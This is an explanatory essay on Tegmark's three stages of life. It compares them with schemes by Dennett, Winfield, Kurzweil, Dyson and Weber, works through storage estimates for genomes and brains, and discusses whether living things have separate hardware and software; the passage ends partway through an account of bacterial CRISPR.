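# Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0: stages of life defined by the power to redesign oneself, and whether AI begins a new one

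## The three stages and the terms they use

Life 1.0, Life 2.0 and Life 3.0 are names for three stages of life that differ in how much of itself a living thing can redesign. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set them out in his 2017 book *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Bacteria belong to Life 1.0 because both their bodies and their behaviour evolved, and a single bacterium can change almost nothing about either. Humans belong to Life 2.0 because they change much of their behaviour by learning but can change little about the bodies they inherit. Life 3.0 would consist of beings that can redesign their bodies as well. None exist yet, but *The Third Stage Of Life?*, an excerpt from the book, suggests that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) may bring them about within the coming century.

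The scheme starts from a deliberately loose definition. Life, for Tegmark, is "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". A stricter definition, for instance one that required cells, might rule out intelligent machines and extraterrestrial civilisations in advance, and he wants to leave room for both. On his view a living thing copies information, and the matter is incidental. When a bacterium copies its DNA, no new atoms come into existence; atoms that were already there take on the same arrangement as the original. (A review of the book, Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, objects that a thermostat seems to meet the definition more easily than a bacterium does.)

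The rest of the account relies heavily on two terms from computing. Hardware is the physical structure of a living thing or machine, such as the sensors and propellers of a bacterium or the bones and nerve cells of a person. Software is all the algorithms and knowledge it uses to process information from its senses and decide what to do. In a person, this includes the ability to recognise a friend's face, walk, read, do sums and tell jokes. The distinction fits computers more obviously than it fits animals, and Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, traces the whole classification to the clean separation of hardware and software in present-day machines.

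The other pair of terms is evolving and designing. A feature evolves when natural selection produces it over generations. It is designed when someone brings it about on purpose or, in the case of software, when an individual acquires it by learning. This is a broad use of "design", since a toddler who learns to walk follows no plan, and Tegmark grants that family and teachers decide most of what a child learns, with the child gradually taking over. The stages rank how much of its own body and behaviour a living thing, lineage or civilisation can deliberately change, which can be called its design capacity.

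### Life 1.0: the bacterium and the sugar

Many bacteria have a sensor that measures the sugar concentration around them, and they swim using flagella, which work like propellers. Tegmark describes the link between the two as a very short program: if the sensor detects less sugar than it did a couple of seconds ago, the flagella reverse their rotation, which changes the bacterium's direction. Because the bacterium keeps its course as long as the sugar level is rising, it tends to reach the sugar without needing a map.

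A bacterium inherits the rule instead of learning it. Its DNA specifies the rule as well as the sensor and the flagella, so its hardware and software both come from natural selection. Members of a population differ, in part because random mutations alter their DNA. Some of these differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves, and the offspring inherit them. Variants that help reproduction then become more common, and small improvements accumulate over many generations without anyone planning them. Some mutations gave the ancestors of today's bacteria better flagella, and others gave them a better rule for using the flagella. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) compares this process to a trial-and-error learning algorithm in which the only reward is the number of offspring.

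The drawback is that evolution is slow. Bacteria often exposed to an antibiotic may evolve resistance to it over many generations, but an individual bacterium exposed to it today doesn't change its behavior.

### Life 2.0: learning and culture

Tegmark's contrasting case is a girl who learns she has a peanut allergy. She stops eating peanuts at once, with no change to her genes or body, and no one has to die for the new behaviour to spread. In his terms, she has updated her software. His other favourite example is learning a language. A pupil who picks French over Spanish is choosing which module to install. In *Life 3.0*, an Ask Biologist podcast interview, Tegmark, a native Swedish speaker, describes his own English in the same way, as something he decided to add.

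Neuroscientists define learning as a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. Evolution also extracts regularities from the world, but learning does so within an animal's own lifetime. Zador pictures learning as a loop inside the loop of evolution. Evolution runs from generation to generation and shapes the brain an animal starts with, and learning adjusts that brain during the animal's life. The two are hard to separate in practice. Young rats form a map of space in the brain the first time they leave the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but what goes on the map depends on where the rat has been. Tegmark's definition allows for this because Life 2.0 designs *much* of its software.

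Learning alone would not take a species very far, because the knowledge would die with the learner. Mice, for example, learn many things but have no language, so most of what they learn is lost when they die. Humans have cumulative culture, which means that people pass on knowledge and techniques and later generations improve them. An average child can therefore learn arithmetic that no single person could have worked out from nothing. Tegmark lists the inventions that sped this up. Spoken language let people share their most useful knowledge so that it could outlive them, writing let them store more than anyone could memorise, and printing, modern science, computers and the internet followed. He notes that human DNA has not evolved dramatically in the past 50,000 years, while the information in brains, books and computers has grown enormously. He concludes that culture now shapes the human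 future and that biological evolution has become almost irrelevant to it.

The power of Life 2.0 therefore comes more from a population of learners than from any one of them. A person who grew up alone would have the same brain but would design very little.

### The storage argument in numbers

Tegmark argues that learning makes so much difference partly because it adds flexibility, as with the peanuts, and partly because it removes a limit on storage. He weighs about 25 times what he weighed at birth, so the width of his mother's birth canal did not limit his final size. Similarly, he argues, most of a person's software arrives after birth, so the amount of information that parents can pass on in DNA does not limit the person's final intelligence.

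The genetic limit can be calculated from the length of the genome. DNA is written in four chemical letters, so each letter carries 2 bits, since two bits have 2 × 2 = 4 possible values. Zador puts the human genome at about 3 billion letters, which makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes at 8 bits to the byte (a more exact count of 3.1 billion letters gives nearly 0.8). Tegmark rounds this up to a gigabyte. He compares this with roughly 100 terabytes, or 100,000 gigabytes, for the synapses, the connections between nerve cells whose strengths change with experience. On these figures, the synapses can hold about 100,000 times as much information as the DNA.

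The DNA figure is secure, but the brain figure is much less certain because it is the number of synapses multiplied by the number of bits each can store, and neither number is known precisely. The best-known measurement of bits per synapse comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They reconstructed a tiny block of rat brain from electron-microscope images and looked for pairs of synapses that connected the same two cell branches and had therefore been through the same history of activity. The two synapses in each pair were nearly the same size. The team calculated from the small differences that a synapse can take at least 26 distinguishable strengths, which corresponds to 4.7 bits. If human synapses are similar and there are 10<sup>14</sup> of them, the total is almost 60 terabytes. Cook (2026), in *On the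 molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, uses much the same inputs and gives an upper bound of 50 terabytes.

Other estimates differ more from Tegmark's figure. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* reports that most computational neuroscientists favour a figure between 10 and 100 terabytes, with guesses running from 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes (2,500 terabytes). The lowest guess is a hundredth of Tegmark's figure, but the argument still holds because one terabyte is about 1,300 times the genome's capacity.

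Zador reaches the same result by estimating the length of a complete wiring list. The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells, so identifying the one a given connection leads to takes about 37 bits. For 10<sup>14</sup> connections that is 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. The small worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, so by the same calculation its full list would fit into about 7 kilobytes. A worm's genes can therefore specify its nervous system connection by connection, while human genes have to supply rules by which the brain wires itself.

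The argument looks good so far, but it does not support Tegmark's stronger conclusion that it is "physically impossible" for a baby to be born speaking perfect English and ready for college entrance exams. He reasons that the DNA has no room for the information, but the 100 terabytes measure how much the synapses could store. Whether a skill could be preloaded depends on how much information the skill contains, which can be much less, just as a short letter can take up very little of a large disk.

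In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) added up what an adult English speaker has to know about the language: the sounds, some 40,000 words and idioms, their meanings, how common they are, and the grammar. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of it is word meaning, at about 300 bits a word, and grammar accounts for fewer than 1,500 bits even on their highest estimate. They present these as back-of-the-envelope figures. But the genome could hold about 480 times as much, so the total would have to be hundreds of times too low for English not to fit.

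Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used rates of learning and forgetting, along with the demands of memory tasks, to estimate how much an adult retains from all experience, exam material included. The estimate was about a billion bits, a sixth of the genome's capacity. Cook gets a higher total, under 4 gigabytes or about five times the genome, by supposing that a person takes in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the rate of 10 bits a second is disputed and cites 28 to 45 bits a second for reading. Even 40 bits a second for a century would add up to only about 16 gigabytes, far below 100 terabytes.

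Animals also show how much behaviour a genome can encode. Zador describes species of deer mice that dig burrows of quite different shapes. When a mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Spiders hunt as soon as they hatch. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, uses artificial neural networks to study how a comparatively simple genome can give rise to such abilities.

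Time is probably a better reason than limited storage for thinking that Life 2.0 had to learn its software. Natural selection would need a great many generations to write English into the genome, and English would change in the meantime. Zador makes the general point with an animal that eats fruit. Evolution can give it a tendency to look for trees, but the groves are in different places, so each animal would have to learn where they are even if it had a gigabyte of spare DNA. The storage figures do show that no genome could specify every synapse of a finished human brain, which is enough to support the distinction between Life 1.0 and Life 2.0.

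### Life 3.0, and the cases in between

However much people learn, their bodies limit them. No living thing can last a million years or travel through space without a spacecraft, and a person cannot get a brain a thousand times larger. Tegmark defines Life 3.0 as life that designs its hardware as well as its software, and he calls it "the master of its own destiny". He has no existing example, but imagines a being that could acquire a new body or a much bigger brain much as we learn a new language.

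Tegmark dates the three stages to about 4 billion years ago, about 100,000 years ago, and perhaps this century. He attributes the last date to many AI researchers, some of whom expect Life 3.0 within the lifetime of people now alive. It deserves no more confidence than other forecasts. The middle date is a round number. Zador dates *Homo sapiens* to a few hundred thousand years ago, earlier than Tegmark's Life 2.0, although a stage defined by learning need not begin with the species.

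Tegmark says the boundaries between the stages are slightly fuzzy, and he uses decimals for borderline cases. Mice might be Life 1.1 because they can learn, but not enough to develop language, and they pass on little of what they learn. Present-day humans might be Life 2.1 because they can give themselves artificial teeth, knees and pacemakers, but they cannot make changes as large as growing ten times taller. In the Ask A Biologist interview, he also mentions cochlear implants, which restore some hearing.

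The decimals are informal and do not all measure the same thing. The mouse's extra tenth reflects learning, while the human's reflects surgery. The human case is also odd because engineers, not the patient, designed the pacemaker, drawing on a century or more of other people's work. If that counts as humans redesigning their hardware, then a civilisation is doing the redesigning, and 2.1 is no longer obviously the right score for a civilisation that builds telescopes, aircraft and computers.

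Puzzles like this one concern whether "hardware", "software" and "design" are definite enough to settle which stage a given creature or machine belongs to. Whether AI begins the third stage is a different question, and it depends in part on what AI systems can do. Someone who finds the three stages clear might still deny that AI starts a new one, arguing that machines which need people to build their chips are not redesigning themselves, or that they are not alive. It is also possible to think the lines between the stages are blurred and yet expect AI to change the course of life on Earth as much as language did.

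## Other schemes that rank life by how it improves its designs

Before Tegmark, other writers had also divided life into stages by how living things change themselves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures by how they find better ways to behave, the inventor Ray Kurzweil by where information is stored, and the physicist Freeman Dyson by whether living things share their genes. They draw their boundaries in different places and disagree about whether AI has anything to do with the next stage. If they had arrived at the same boundaries from different measures, that would be some reason to think the boundaries are real. Since they didn't, Tegmark's stages may depend heavily on what he chose to measure.

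### Dennett's tower and Winfield's extra floor

In Dennett's view, a design gets better only through some form of trial and error, in which variants are produced and tested and the better ones survive. Natural selection does this over generations, and an animal does it when it repeats whatever brought it food last time. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett arranged the different forms of trial and error into a "Tower of Generate and Test".

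The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes the tower's four floors in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, can adapt only by mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures (named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures (after the philosopher Karl Popper) can try out an action in their heads and drop it if they expect it to go badly. Gregorian creatures (after the psychologist Richard Gregory) use language and other tools to adopt what others have found out.

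Suppose the danger is thin ice. In a Darwinian population, individuals that inherit a habit of walking on it drown, and after enough generations the habit is rare. A Skinnerian animal falls through near the bank, climbs out and keeps off the ice afterwards. A Popperian animal imagines falling through and walks around the ice, and a Gregorian animal avoids it after reading a warning sign.

Dennett therefore has three boundaries between a bacterium and a person, where Tegmark has one. Tegmark counts all learning as redesigning software, while Dennett also considers the risk involved, since an animal that can learn only by acting can die of its first mistake. But none of Dennett's four floors involves changing the body, so his tower has no counterpart to Tegmark's second boundary, between Life 2.0 and Life 3.0.

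In *Walterian Creatures*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2007) proposes another floor of Dennett's tower for intelligent machines that have become independent of the people who made them. He also mentions a floor that Dennett added for science, on the grounds that scientists test hypotheses together and in public. Walterian creatures are named after W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist whom Winfield credits with the first electromechanical robot that could move about on its own. Winfield imagines a robot exploring a little-known planet. It simulates many generations of evolution to find a better body for the conditions, then rebuilds parts of itself to match. He compares this to a person falling into a river and growing gills before drowning. Walterian creatures could also download a skill as soon as any one of them had learned it.

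Winfield says the defining feature of these creatures is that they are artificial, but so is a robot vacuum cleaner. His robot explorer is remarkable because, unlike the vacuum cleaner, it can redesign its own body and no longer depends on its makers. If redesigning the body is what matters, the new floor is equivalent to Life 3.0, though Winfield reaches it by a different argument.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

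*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divides the whole history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored. Atoms and molecules hold it in the first epoch, DNA in the second and brains in the third. In the fourth, the epoch of technology, hardware and software designs also hold it. Human intelligence merges with its technology in the fifth, and in the sixth intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter across the universe.

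Each epoch uses the previous epoch's ways of processing information to build the next, which Kurzweil calls indirection. Evolution working through DNA produced brains, and one species with a good brain and an opposable thumb produced technology. The later epochs also move faster. He estimates that the most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, whereas computing capacity was roughly doubling every year when he wrote. (He grants that neither figure measures intelligence by itself.)

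Kurzweil does not give AI an epoch of its own. It belongs to the fourth epoch as a human technology and helps to open the fifth when people merge with it. He thinks people will want to merge because the brain has only a hundred trillion connections, all very slow. Unlike Tegmark's Life 3.0, which could consist entirely of machines, Kurzweil's fifth epoch requires people.

It is hard to tell whether the fifth epoch has begun. In a Big Think video, Kurzweil places the present in the advanced stage of the fourth epoch and says the fifth will need machines as intelligent as people and nanotechnology to put them inside the body. The Blog of the APA's *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (2024), a post about his more recent book, interprets him as saying that the fifth epoch is already here because brain–computer interfaces can connect a person's nerve cells to a machine. An implant that lets someone move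 a cursor would be enough to mark the fifth epoch under the post's interpretation, but not under the criteria in the video. Pacemakers make the boundary between Tegmark's stages similarly hard to draw.

### Dyson's Darwinian interlude

In his essay *Our Biotech Future* (The New York Review of Books, 2007), Dyson considers how genes travel, starting from the work of the microbiologist Carl Woese. Comparisons of the genomes of ancient lineages show many cases in which genes crossed between lineages, and these become more common further back in time. Woese inferred that early life had no separate species and was instead a community of cells that shared their genes. A useful chemical process that evolved in one cell could spread to all the others. Evolution could be fast because different improvements could evolve in different cells at the same time.

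According to Dyson, this ended about three billion years ago, when one cell became more efficient than its neighbours and stopped sharing. Its descendants were the first species of bacteria. Two other cells later did the same and became the ancestors of the archaea, another large group of microbes, and the eukaryotes, which include plants and animals. Dyson calls the age of separate species the "Darwinian interlude" and thinks it slowed evolution, because established species change little and usually have to die out before new ones can replace them.

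Dyson ends the interlude about ten thousand years ago, when humans began to dominate the biosphere. Cultural evolution spreads ideas between unrelated people, and he estimates that it is a thousand times faster than Darwinian evolution. Genetic engineering then revives the old sharing of genes by moving them from microbes into plants and animals. He expects gardeners and pigeon breeders to have do-it-yourself genetic engineering kits, and he imagines crops with black silicon leaves that capture sunlight far more efficiently than the best crops, which reach 1 per cent. AI plays no part in this. In a 2005 version, Dyson predicted that species would no longer exist. In the 2007 essay, he makes an exception for humans, who would redesign the rest of life but remain a separate species.

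Dyson's scheme switches from genes to ideas halfway through. Ten thousand years ago genes still stayed largely within species and only ideas moved freely, so the interlude ends then only if ideas are treated like genes. Woese's community of cells is also a hypothesis about a period from which little evidence survives. Still, Dyson's history separates gene-sharing cells from the species that replaced them, while Tegmark's scale of design capacity would put both in Life 1.0. That scale misses that a cell changes its own hardware within its lifetime when it picks up a working gene from a neighbour, though nobody designed the change.

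### Five test cases

The table classifies five cases under the schemes, with Tegmark's in the first column. An AI agent here means a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps, such as searching the web or running code. Several entries are inferences from the definitions, because the writers don't discuss every case.

| Test case | Life 1.0 to 3.0 | Tower of Generate and Test | Six epochs | Darwinian interlude |
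|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Life 1.0 | Darwinian | Epoch 2 (DNA) | Evolves by the interlude's rules, though it still swaps some genes |
| Bee | Between 1.0 and 2.0, like the mouse | Skinnerian | Epoch 3 (brains) | Evolves by the interlude's rules |
| Crow | Between 1.0 and 2.0 | Skinnerian, perhaps Popperian | Epoch 3 (brains) | Evolves by the interlude's rules |
| Modern human | Life 2.0, or 2.1 with implants | Gregorian | Epoch 4, or the start of 5 | Past the interlude, through culture |
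| Present-day AI agent | Unclear: people build its hardware and much of its software | Artificial, like a Walterian, but does not rebuild its own body | Epoch 4, as a human technology | No separate place: a product of human culture |

The schemes differ most in how they rank the bee and the crow. In Dyson's, neither differs from bacteria in any way that matters, and in Kurzweil's they share an epoch. Only the tower offers a principled way to tell them apart, and the evidence for ranking the crow higher is weaker than one might expect. Bees, whose brains measure about one cubic millimetre, can learn to pick the larger of two objects and then apply the rule to a new pair, even when the right choice is not the object most like the one that earned the reward. As Godfrey-Smith reports, Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box in 2014 to see whether they could work out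 a new action from watching cause and effect, much as a person who sees wind shake fruit from a tree might think of shaking the branch. Two-year-old children could do this, but the crows only repeated what had already earned them food.

The schemes hardly agree on what they are classifying, which affects how each treats an AI agent. Dennett sorts creatures, so an agent has to be placed on a floor of his tower. Kurzweil and Dyson sort periods, so an agent can be a product of the current period without being a new kind of creature. Tegmark assigns stages to individual organisms and also dates each stage, so the question of whether AI "begins" Life 3.0 can refer either to the first machine that meets the definition or to the start of a new period. The first such machine could appear long before machines of its kind changed much.

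The anthropologist Weber (2023) numbers the stages of human evolution from 1.0 to 5.0 in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*. In Evolution 4.0, or "intentional evolution", people use technology to alter their own gene pool, and Weber cites He Jiankui's genome editing as a sign of where this could lead. Machines that improve and reproduce themselves do not displace biological humans until Evolution 5.0. Tegmark forecasts that AI will reach Life 3.0 first, but his definition does not require silicon, so people who redesigned their own bodies thoroughly enough with gene editing would meet it without any AI.

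### Counting milestones

Of the four, Kurzweil tries most directly to show that his sequence is in the data. For each landmark from the origin of life to the personal computer, he plots how long ago it happened against how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances multiply the number of years by the same amount. The points lie close to a straight line, which runs from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

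The line means that the wait from each landmark to the next is about half the time from the earlier landmark to the present. Life began roughly four billion years ago, so the two-billion-year gap fits, as does the fourteen-year gap after the personal computer, which came some thirty years before the book. If one landmark came *T* years ago, the later ones came about *T*/2, *T*/4, *T*/8 and so on years ago. Landmarks spaced this way crowd towards the present, whatever date that is. Someone who made a list in 1900 with the same proportions would have found history speeding up towards 1900.

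That raises a suspicion about how such lists come about. People know more about recent events and care more about them, so they may include more of them. Kurzweil's own chart gives the computer and the personal computer a point each, while complex cells and multicellular organisms share one. (So do the telephone, electricity and radio, to be fair.)

Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He plots fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points form a thicker band with the same trend. The physicist and futurist Theodore Modis, who supplied two of the lists, grouped the events into 28 "canonical milestones", which also come at an accelerating pace.

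This addresses the objection that Kurzweil picked the events to suit himself, but not the more serious objection that everyone picks them in the same way. Pooling lists cancels out errors that differ from author to author, but these authors were all looking back from about the same time and probably share a bias towards recent events. Lists from several centuries would be a much better check.

The trend also fails when someone extends it. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) points out that the chart stops about thirty years before the book came out. It continues the line to the previous month, by which time world-changing inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. The halving rule gives a similar answer, since a landmark one month old should have a successor after about two weeks. Modis (2012) turned against the extrapolation himself. He calculated that, on the exponential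 pattern, 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century, and such events were already overdue when he wrote. He thought it more likely that the rate of change would soon begin to slow. The year 2025 is now over, and it would be hard to name that many events in it on the scale of nuclear energy or the discovery of the structure of DNA. This is evidence against the curve and any date predicted from it. Technology may still have changed faster in recent centuries than in the Stone Age.

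Weber has better material for finding a boundary, because skull volume can be measured. He collected the volumes of 193 fossil skulls from roughly the last seven million years and fitted a line with two bends. The best fit puts the bends at about 2.1 million years ago and 113,000 years ago. Brain volume grows by about 25 millilitres per million years before the first bend, 431 between the two, and 1,765 after the second. The second bend is close to Tegmark's date for Life 2.0, although its standard error is 64,000 years.

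But Weber chose the number of bends by looking at the plot, and used the computer only to place them. The fitted lines also meet at the bends, so brains began to grow faster at each date without jumping in size. Brain size does not track culture very well either, since one study he cites found slightly smaller brains in later *Homo sapiens* than in earlier ones. He concedes that calling a change a "leap" is subjective. He points out that the past century of progress in computing and genetics came in small steps, but would look like a sudden jump to an archaeologist 40,000 years from now. His stages 4.0 and 5.0 have no fossil evidence.

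### Capacities that have to come first

Dates are a weak basis for stages if almost any smooth process looks like a series of leaps from far enough away. Godfrey-Smith offers a test based on order instead. A sequence is tower-like if one capacity must evolve before another, or at least always does, especially if the later creatures keep both, so that every species with the second capacity also has the first.

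The usual objection to towers is that evolution produces branching trees instead. The psychologists Russell Gray and Alex Taylor worried that Dennett's tower keeps too much of the *scala naturae*, the old ladder of nature on which every creature has a rank. On a tree, neither bees nor humans are a failed version of the other. Godfrey-Smith accepts the tree but denies that it rules out a tower. Suppose that capacity X evolves early and many branches inherit it. Capacity Y evolves later, several times, but only on branches that already have X. The animals still form a tree, and no single line runs from the lowest to the highest, but every species with Y also has X, except any that have since lost X.

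He tests this on animal learning, using a 2013 review of invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. He also adds a step that Dennett left out, classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Skinnerian creatures are those capable of instrumental learning, which means learning from the results of their own actions. Classical conditioning appears almost everywhere among animals with a left and a right side, including the worm *C. elegans*, and one study reports it in a sea anemone. Instrumental learning is less widespread. Bees, crabs and crickets can do it, but the review found no reports of it in spiders, wasps or any worm. Taken at face value, these findings support the bottom of the tower, because every animal that learns from its own actions can also learn by classical conditioning, while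 many animals can learn only by classical conditioning.

A plausible reason for the order is that classical conditioning needs little more than connections that strengthen when two nerve cells fire together. To learn from its own actions, an animal must also register the results and let them change what it does next time.

Scientists cannot easily prove that an animal is unable to learn something, and they are less likely to publish failed attempts, so some animals may be capable of kinds of learning that nobody has recorded in them. Some specialists also doubt that experiments can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning. A rat that presses a lever for food might be learning about its action, or learning that the experience of pressing predicts food.

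Godfrey-Smith describes at least four ways of going beyond Dennett's Skinnerian floor: handling abstract ideas, reasoning about causes, making mental maps and copying others. Animals combine these abilities differently rather than gaining them in a single sequence. Bees seem to abstract, map and copy without a rich idea of cause. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays, neither known for being very social, can learn by imitation. An animal can therefore learn from others before it can run experiments in its head, so Dennett's top two floors have no fixed order.

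The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1989 that copying need not raise a population's average fitness. In his model, some individuals learn by trial and error and others save the effort by copying whatever is common around them. Copiers do well while they are rare. As they spread, fewer individuals check what works, and when the environment changes the copiers go on copying outdated behaviour. On Rogers's assumptions, the population settles into a mixture whose average fitness is no higher than before anyone copied. Simple copying therefore cannot explain what is special about Life 2.0. People also improve what they copy and choose whom to copy, which makes human culture cumulative.

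The survey also complicates Dennett's main idea. Classical conditioning probably came before instrumental learning. If so, natural selection first produced animals that learned by absorbing regularities from their surroundings, and only later ones that learned by trial and error.

### Dennett on the steps between floors

Another philosopher, Hayley Clatterbuck, pressed Dennett on how evolution could have got from one floor to the next. Small adjustments to existing traits do not obviously add up to human abilities that seem to have no counterpart even in closely related species. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) admits he skimped on the transitions and sketches them. He says all four kinds of creature are deliberate oversimplifications, "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds". He wants to keep Darwin's gradual change while marking plateaus, which he compares to biologists'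 major evolutionary transitions.

Dennett proposes that animals that get hints fall between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. Some options feel bad to these animals before they try them, though they do not simulate the outcomes. His example is the Garcia effect, in which a rat that falls ill once after a meal avoids that flavour from then on. The rat does better than an animal that has to be sick several times to learn, but it has no real model of what happened, and an experimenter can easily fool it by pairing illness with a harmless food. Gradual improvements in these hints could lead to creatures that test their options in advance.

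To explain the step to Gregorian creatures, he suggests that people could use words before they understood them. Understanding grew out of the practice, and a readiness to cooperate could have evolved along with it. He says that "maybe" the social life of our ancestors explains why only humans took this step.

The sketch shows that the steps could have been gradual, which is enough to answer the charge that Dennett's tower requires miracles. It also makes the floors harder to tell apart. Godfrey-Smith had complained that Dennett sometimes calls an animal Popperian as soon as anything filters its actions beforehand, a standard so low that classical conditioning would meet it. The hints have the same problem. Dennett uses the Garcia effect to connect the second floor to the third, but researchers have found something like it in *C. elegans*, which is not known to be Skinnerian and so may not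 have reached even the second.

The lower floors of the tower can be studied by comparing many species. Instrumental learning probably evolved several times, so researchers can look for an animal that has it without classical conditioning. Cumulative culture on the human scale has appeared in only one lineage, and Life 3.0 in none, so nobody can yet check in the same way what has to come before them. AI agents already break the nesting, in a sense, because they draw on what people have written, much as a Gregorian creature does, without having been animals that learned to find their own food. People needed language before they could build such machines, but the machines did not have to pass through the earlier stages themselves. This order fits Kurzweil's indirection, in which each stage builds the next, better than it fits a tower, and it gives very little evidence about which abilities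 a machine must have before it can redesign itself.

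## Whether living things have separate hardware and software

Tegmark's stages depend on the idea that a living thing can change its software while its hardware stays the same. A laptop's owner can install a new program without touching the chips, but this separation is harder to picture in a brain, which changes physically when it learns, or in a bacterium, whose DNA is both a set of instructions and a working part of the cell. If living things don't have two separate parts to redesign, the stages need another basis.

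### Why the line is clean in a computer

Rapaport's *Philosophy of Computer Science* (2023) compares a machine wired for one task to a music box, which plays only the tune built into it, and a general-purpose computer to a player piano, which plays any tune punched into a paper roll. The general-purpose computer has only one built-in procedure, which is to fetch an instruction, carry it out, and then fetch the next. Operators of some early computers changed the program by rewiring the machine or resetting its switches, so the program was part of the hardware. Once engineers stored programs in memory, a computer could switch from payroll to chess without rewiring.

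The same program also has to run on more than one machine. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) places the boundary between software and hardware at the instruction set, a fixed list of the operations a type of processor can perform, such as adding two numbers. A program specifies which operations to perform, in what order, and what to do with the results. Engineers can make the circuits smaller or faster, and old programs will still run as long as the new circuits perform every operation on the list.

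Digital programs are also easy to copy exactly. Suber (1988), in *What is Software?*, describes a disk as a grid of tiny magnetic cells, each set to north or south. Graph paper filled in with 1s and 0s could hold the same information. Since each cell has only two permitted states, a machine that reads a slightly weak north can write a full-strength one, so small errors don't build up from copy to copy. Abbott, in *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions)*, points out that the "on" and "off" of a light switch are abstractions, and that people build the switch so that they can understand its positions that way. Engineers likewise work hard to maintain the clean line between hardware and software in a computer.

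### Moor's argument that the line depends on the user

In "Three Myths of Computer Science" (1978), the philosopher James Moor argues that even in a computer, the line between software and hardware depends on people's purposes. He calls it a myth that they are fundamentally different kinds of thing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains, he accepts that a program can be described either as symbols or as a physical arrangement. But he thinks no program exists without some physical form, even if only ink on paper.

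Moor defines software relative to a particular person and computer, as the programs that can run on the computer and that "contain instructions the person can change". Hardware is the rest of the system. Rapaport concludes from this definition that a program written in Java is software for a programmer who can edit it, but hardware for a user who can't read Java or has no access to the code. Similarly, an old computer's wiring can be software for a technician who can rewire it.

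Governments have also had to draw this line. Rapaport recounts a case from the 1990s in which the US State Department allowed the export of a cryptography book containing the printed source code of several algorithms, but not the export of the same code on a floppy disk. The obvious difference was that a computer could read the disk directly.

Suber goes further than Moor and argues that hardware is also software, because every physical object has a pattern and any pattern could serve as a program for some possible machine. On that view a rock has software, so the word no longer helps to rank anything. Moor's definition is more useful here because Tegmark's stages also depend on who can change what. But what counts as software then depends on which person we mean. Nobody could edit a bacterium's DNA a century ago and now a laboratory can, so for biologists the DNA has gone from hardware to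 software without the bacterium changing. For Tegmark's purposes, the "person" has to be the living thing itself or the civilisation it belongs to.

### Synapses and DNA

Learning changes the brain's hardware as well as its software, so the girl who learned to avoid peanuts did, strictly speaking, change her body. When two connected nerve cells are repeatedly active together, the synapse between them can gain receptor molecules and grow larger, and lasting memories generally require the cells to make new proteins.

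Saving a file also changes the disk, so the objection needs more than the fact that learning changes the brain. The stronger version is that the part of the brain that changes also does the thinking. In a computer, a disk stores a program and a separate processor runs it, so deleting the file leaves the processor as it was. A synapse stores part of what a person has learned and also carries the signals with which the person thinks, so the brain has no separate processor that stays the same. A file can also sit almost anywhere on the disk, whereas the strength of a synapse means little apart from the two cells it connects. A pupil can't send her French to a classmate as a file, because the classmate's brain has no matching set of cells and connections to receive it.

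DNA raises a similar problem. In Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, Tegmark describes life as a system whose information, or software, determines both its behaviour and the blueprints for its hardware. That would make the whole genome software, including the genes for flagella. But DNA is also a molecule that takes part in the cell's chemistry. Some stretches work as a record, which the cell copies into RNA, a related molecule, and translates into proteins. Others bind proteins that block or start the copying of a nearby gene. How tightly the cell packs its DNA also affects which genes it can use.

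*The Organism as a System* (Nicholson, 2026) discusses the biologist François Jacob's comparison of DNA to a computer's tape. The comparison fits the parts of DNA that encode proteins fairly well, but it fits the rest badly. A cell also uses its DNA to make the proteins that read it, whereas a laptop doesn't use the files on its disk to build its processor.

### Bacteria that remember viruses

Tegmark's claim that a single bacterium doesn't change its behaviour when it meets an antibiotic is too strong, since some bacteria respond to tetracycline by making pumps that remove it. However, they inherited that response, so it fits his definition. CRISPR, a defence many bacteria have against viruses, is a harder case. It includes a stretch of the chromosome where a short repeated sequence alternates with fragments of DNA, many from viruses that infected the cell or its ancestors.

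The record grows when a virus injects its DNA and the cell survives, for instance because the virus is defective. Two proteins, Cas1 and Cas2, capture a fragment of the viral DNA, typically about 30 letters long. They insert it into the record, usually at one end, and the cell adds another copy of the repeat. The fragments therefore lie roughly in the order the cell and its ancestors acquired them.

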